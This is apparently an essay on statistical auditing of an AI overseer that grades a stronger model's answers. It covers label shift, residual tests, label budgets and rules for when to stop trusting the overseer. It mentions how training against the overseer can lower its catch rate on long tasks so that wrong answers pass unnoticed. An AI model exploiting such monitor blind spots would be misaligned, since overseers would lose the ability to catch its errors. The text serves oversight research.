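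Reweighting can help even when the overseer itself has become worse. In the second row of the opening table, true accuracy is 68%. The reweighted prediction of 80% is 12 points too high, which is a large error, but the original 90% is 22 points too high. The danger is in treating the 80% as a measurement when it is closer to an upper limit.

In one respect, *RLSbench* is probably more favourable to label shift than oversight will be, because it changes the mix independently of everything else. In oversight, a new release of the stronger model can change the tasks and the answers together. The label-shift approximation is therefore most reasonable between releases, when the stronger model is fixed and the mix changes for outside reasons, such as a large new customer sending mostly long tasks of a familiar kind.

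## Telling a changed mix from changed behaviour

When the classifier labels 52% of live queries "long", up from 24%, a developer who assumes label shift concludes that 60% of live queries are long tasks. A developer who assumes covariate shift concludes that only 37% are, because 67% of the queries labelled "long" and 5.3% of the others would still be long tasks. Both conclusions fit the labels exactly. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that nobody can estimate an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy from unlabelled data unless the assumed kind of shift leaves only one possible relation between inputs and correct labels. No single method can therefore be right under both label shift and covariate shift.

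Checks on unlabelled queries can disprove an assumption but not confirm it. They are worth running first because they take almost no effort.

### Comparing the reweighted reference set with the live queries

In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to check whether label shift holds. The developer estimates the weights, applies them to the reference queries, and compares the weighted average of their kernel features with the average for the live queries. If label shift holds, the distance between the two averages should be no larger than sampling noise would produce. Unlike the earlier tests for a new mix, this residual test allows the mix to change and looks for differences that the change doesn't explain.

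With two situations and a yes-or-no label, there is one unknown share to estimate and one observed share to estimate it from. Any labelled share between 10% and 80% therefore matches some mix exactly, leaving no mismatch that could indicate changed behaviour. When wordier routine questions raised the share of queries labelled "long" to 56%, the estimate was 66% long tasks, and a reference set reweighted to that mix would also have 56% of its queries labelled "long". Adding situations doesn't help if the classifier has one label for each, because the number of unknown shares grows as fast as the number of observed ones.

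A second feature makes label shift testable. In the earlier sample of 200 queries, 50% had the label "long" and 48% had a file attached, and the best mix missed this pair of averages by 0.045. If the reference averages are exact, the standard error of that gap is about 0.031. Chance would produce a gap at least as large about 15% of the time, so the sample gives no reason to doubt label shift. With the wordier routine questions, 56% of queries would have the label but only 28% would have a file, and the best mix would miss by 0.16, or about five standard errors.

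A single graded score can also be enough to tell the two apart, because a changed mix has to reproduce the score's whole distribution. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, find the mixture of the two reference score distributions that is closest to the live one. They then simulate data from that mixture to see how large a gap chance alone would leave. In their simulations, one class rose from 20% to 60% of cases, as in the running example. The test kept to its 5% false-alarm rate and usually had high power when the scores within a class changed. But its power fell again when the changed class came to look just like the other one. If routine questions came to score exactly like long tasks, a mix of 100% long tasks would fit perfectly.

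More generally, the test misses any drift that looks like a change in the mix. If 43% rather than 20% of the wordier routine questions came with a file, both features would give an estimate of 66% long tasks, and the gap would disappear.

The developer can add the overseer's flags as another feature. The test would then detect the earlier fall in the catch rate on long tasks from 50% to 10%, because that fall halved the overall flag rate. But the flag rate would fall by the same amount if the stronger model stopped making mistakes on long tasks. A stricter standard for correct answers would leave every feature unchanged, so the test would miss it.

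### Disagreement and impossible estimates

Under label shift, every sound estimator should approach the same mix, so comparing several estimators is an informal residual test. In the example of the wordier routine questions, the earlier estimates ranged from 54% to 66% long tasks, depending on the method, whereas an estimate from attachments alone gives the true 20%.

Poor calibration can also make the EM estimate differ from the confusion-matrix estimate. To separate the two causes, the developer can resample held-out reference queries to match the estimated mix and run both methods on them. If the estimates differ there too, poor calibration is the likely cause. If they differ only on live queries, the queries within a situation have probably changed. The comparison should use the standard error of the difference, found by resampling, because two estimates from the same queries share much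 of their noise.

An impossible estimate, such as a negative share, is another warning, but in the running example it appears only when the labelled share is below 10% or above 80%. The wordier questions leave the labelled share at 56%, so the estimate doesn't look unusual. Agreement between BBSE and EM is also weak reassurance if both use the same classifier.

### Checking the situation by hand

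Deciding whether a query is routine or long usually takes much less skill than deciding whether its answer is right. A person could therefore record which situation each of 20 random live queries belongs to before anyone judges an answer. About 13 would be long if the 66% estimate were right, but only about four if wordier routine questions had caused that estimate. The sample would also have a 99% chance of including at least one example of a new situation that made up a fifth of traffic.

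The betting test by Choi suits these labels because the developer can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Choi shows that when the proposed weights are right, the expected number of labels is roughly

log(1/α) / γ,

where α is the false-alarm rate and γ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corrected and original probabilities. For weights of 0.5 and 3, γ is about 0.20, so a test at the 5% level needs about 15 labels. With the wordier questions, a bet on the mistaken weights would lose money quickly. The developer must estimate the weights from one batch of queries and test them on another.

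Labels for the situation don't show whether the overseer still judges each kind of query as well as before.

### Models that let more than the mix change

Instead of only testing label shift, a developer can fit a model that assumes less. The sparse joint shift of Chen and colleagues, introduced in the first section, assumes that

p(other features | changed features, y) = q(other features | changed features, y).

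Their estimator, SEES, searches for weights that depend only on the label and a few features and that make the reference inputs match the live ones. The features it selects also help explain what changed. The answer is unique only if the linear independence described earlier holds and no more than half of the features have changed. Otherwise, every feature could be listed as changed in at least one of two competing explanations, leaving no feature that both treat as fixed to compare.

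*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* proves that if the sparse joint shift assumption holds for one set of changed features, it also holds for any larger set that contains it. Listing an extra feature as changed therefore never makes the assumption false, but it leaves less information for identifying the answer. The same paper finds inconsistencies in the SEES algorithms that could make it harder for them to find the best solution.

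For an overseer, the natural changed feature is the situation z, which leads back to the earlier assumption that p(x|y, z) stays fixed. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, use this assumption in their conditional probability shift model. Their correction multiplies the reference probability of each verdict by a ratio that depends on the situation, then renormalises:

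q(y|x, z) ∝ p(y|x, z) · q(y|z) / p(y|z).

The method models q(y|z) with a regression fitted by EM. This matters when changes in different groups cancel out. For example, if a disease's rate falls from 20% to 10% among the young and rises from 40% to 50% among the old, and the two groups are equally large, the overall rate stays at 30%. A label-shift correction based on the overall rate would therefore change nothing.

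Teisseyre and Mielniczuk also tested their model on hospital records by resampling patients. In one test for chronic lung disease, the disease rate was 5% at all ages in the source data but 75% among older patients in the target data. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, was 0.51 without correction, 0.63 with EM under label shift, 0.61 with SEES and 0.80 with their model. SEES did slightly better in a similar test where the source rate was 20%. The resampling ensured that the assumption held. They leave open how to choose z from data and how much small violations of the assumption matter.

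Cheng, Maity and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift*, make the same assumption about groups but use a different model for the weights:

w(z, y) = exp(α_y + β_y z).

With two situations coded 0 and 1, this formula allows any set of weights. If z were the number of steps in a run, the logarithm of the weight would have to be linear in z for each verdict.

| Model | What may change | What must stay fixed | What identifies the answer |
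|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift in the situation | The mix | Queries and answers within each situation | Situations with linearly independent distributions |
| Sparse joint shift | Correct verdicts and a few features | Other features, given the verdict and the changed features | Few changed features, and linearly independent distributions of the rest |
| Conditional probability shift | The share of wrong answers in each situation, and the mix | How right and wrong answers look within each situation | Recorded situations, good reference probabilities and a suitable regression |
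| Group-label shift | The same | The same | Both verdicts possible for every query, and verdict probabilities that vary within enough different situations |

If the overseer's pass or flag is the only evidence about an answer, fitting these models separately for each situation amounts to applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each situation. It fails in the same way if the overseer's catch rate has changed.

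### Fresh verdicts in each situation

The only direct way to tell whether the overseer has become worse is to compare its verdicts on live answers with the correct ones. The number of correct verdicts needed depends on the smallest change that matters. The table uses a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. The last column allows for uncertainty in the old 70%, which came from only 200 reference tasks.

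| True accuracy on long tasks | Labels needed if the old 70% is exact | Labels needed if it came from 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44 | 62 |
| 60% | 172 | about 1,100 |
| 65% | 676 | No number is enough |

With 200 reference tasks, a developer would detect a fall to 65% only about a third of the time, even with unlimited live labels. A developer who needs to detect it more reliably has to enlarge the reference set as well.

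The audit should measure the catch rate separately from accuracy, because a fall in the catch rate can take far fewer labels to detect. In the earlier example of training against the overseer, detecting the two-point fall in its accuracy on long tasks would take about 4,200 labels. Detecting the fall in its catch rate from 50% to 17% would take roughly 50 labelled long tasks, enough to include about 16 wrong answers. The answers must come from the current model, because error rates measured on another model may not carry over, as Fiedler found.

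If the aim is a precise estimate of overall live accuracy, the best division of labels is Neyman allocation, which *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies to human evaluation. Each situation receives labels in proportion to

live share × standard deviation of the outcome.

The standard deviations here are 0.22 for routine questions and 0.46 for long tasks, so 76% of the labels should go to long tasks. With 200 labels split this way, the standard error of overall accuracy would be 2.6 points. Splitting the labels in proportion to the live shares would give 2.7 points, and using the old reference shares would give 4.4. Using the new mix therefore matters much more than refining the split further.

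The standard deviations are unknown beforehand, but rough guesses can work. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) used a small model's uncertainty to guess where a larger model's results would vary most. This beat equal and proportional allocation at nearly all budgets, and its average squared error was about 16% lower than with simple random sampling.

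If every routine verdict in the reference set were correct, the estimated standard deviation would be zero and the formula would assign no labels to routine questions, so any new problem there would go unnoticed. A minimum of 59 labels per situation would avoid this, since 59 correct verdicts in a row rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

### When people can't label the hard cases

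Human labels may also be wrong, especially on long tasks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that an audit then measures agreement with the human, which can differ from correctness. Suppose the overseer judges 70% of answers to long tasks correctly, while a person recognises 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 10% of the right ones. The two agree on 66% of answers if their mistakes are unrelated, and on 85% if the person makes mistakes only where the overseer does too.

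If the human's and the overseer's mistakes are unrelated and the human error rates are known, inverting a two-by-two matrix recovers the overseer's true rates, much as BBSE recovers a mix. Finding the human error rates requires some cases with reliable answers, such as coding tasks with thorough automated tests. But unrelated mistakes are a strong assumption for long tasks, where the same missing detail could mislead both the human and the overseer.

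Leaving out the cases that nobody can settle can bias the estimate of the overseer's accuracy. Suppose labellers settle 60 of 100 long tasks and find the overseer right on 51. Its accuracy on the settled cases is 85%, but on all 100 it could be anywhere from 51% to 91%. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) simulated a similar problem in surveys, in which people's likelihood of replying depended on the answer they would have given. The corrected estimates stayed badly biased, and the 95% intervals contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time. A developer in this position should report the full range or pay for more expert review.

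### How large an unseen change would matter

Even a good audit can miss small changes. A sensitivity bound shows how large a missed change would have to be to reverse a decision. Suppose the developer will use the overseer as long as its live accuracy is at least 75%, and the estimate is 80%. If accuracy in each situation stayed the same, long tasks would have to rise from 60% to 80% of queries to bring overall accuracy down to 75%. If the mix stayed the same, accuracy on long tasks would only have to fall from 70% to 62%, which means one more mistake in every twelve long tasks.

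*The s-value* (2021) puts changes of different kinds on one scale. In its original form, it finds the smallest change in a distribution that reverses the sign of a statistical result:

s = largest value of exp(−D) among the distributions that reverse the result,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the current distribution. A value near 1 means that a very small change would be enough. A second version allows only chosen variables to change, and *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) develops a similar measure for performance under distribution shift. With the 75% threshold, s is 0.91 if only the mix can change and 0.99 if only the accuracy on long tasks can. In terms of D, the change in the mix would have to be about ten times as large.

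*Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022) notes that any statistical finding breaks down under some shift, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of shift would break it. The margin a decision needs therefore depends on the changes the developer expects. If accuracy on long tasks moved by ten points after the last release, a decision is not safe when an eight-point fall would reverse it.

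A developer can also put limits on the overseer's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits, set separately for each group of cases, into a maximum-likelihood estimate. Suppose the overseer flags 30% of long tasks, its catch rate is between 40% and 60%, and its false-alarm rate is between 5% and 15%. The Rogan–Gladen formula then puts the share of wrong answers between 33% and 71%. If the catch rate could be as low as 30%, the upper limit would rise to 100%.

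### Reweight, relabel or stop

Tigre and Souto propose a decision rule for language models that imitate survey respondents. They distinguish a sample with the wrong mix of people, which weighting may fix, from wrong responses for those people, which weighting can't fix. They run the easiest checks first and decide whether to trust, correct or reject the results for each segment. Checks without human data can justify rejecting a segment's results but never trusting them. The same principle applies to an overseer.

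The developer should write down the thresholds before looking at the results and test the checks on changes of known size. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, did both for models that predict loan defaults. Between 2013 and 2016 the default rate rose from 16% to 23%, and adding one constant to the log-odds of every prediction removed most of the resulting calibration error. But when they deliberately altered labels, their checks responded only to the larger alterations, so the checks could not rule out subtler drift. For an overseer, the developer could make some routine questions wordier, or plant mistakes in long answers, and see which checks respond.

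The following rule applies to each situation separately.

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Hand-checked situations match the estimated mix, and fresh verdicts fit the old catch and false-alarm rates | **Reweight** the old results to the new mix |
| The overseer's rates have changed, but it still flags wrong answers much more often than right ones | **Relabel**: measure new rates on live answers, then apply the new mix |
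| It flags right and wrong answers about equally often, nobody can label enough cases reliably, or a plausible unseen change would reverse the decision | **Stop relying** on the overseer in that situation |

If the hand-checked situations don't match the estimated mix but the overseer's rates are unchanged, the developer should count situations by hand until someone recalibrates the classifier. Stopping use of the overseer means sending the answers to people or a better overseer and keeping them out of the stronger model's training data.

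In the running example, the developer can reweight both situations as long as the catch rate on long tasks stays near 50%. If that catch rate falls to 17% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, relabelling is no longer enough. The Rogan–Gladen formula would divide by a difference of about 0.07, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the estimated share of wrong answers by about 15 points. The developer should stop using the overseer for long tasks, but can keep using it for routine questions if labels on those questions still support the old rates.
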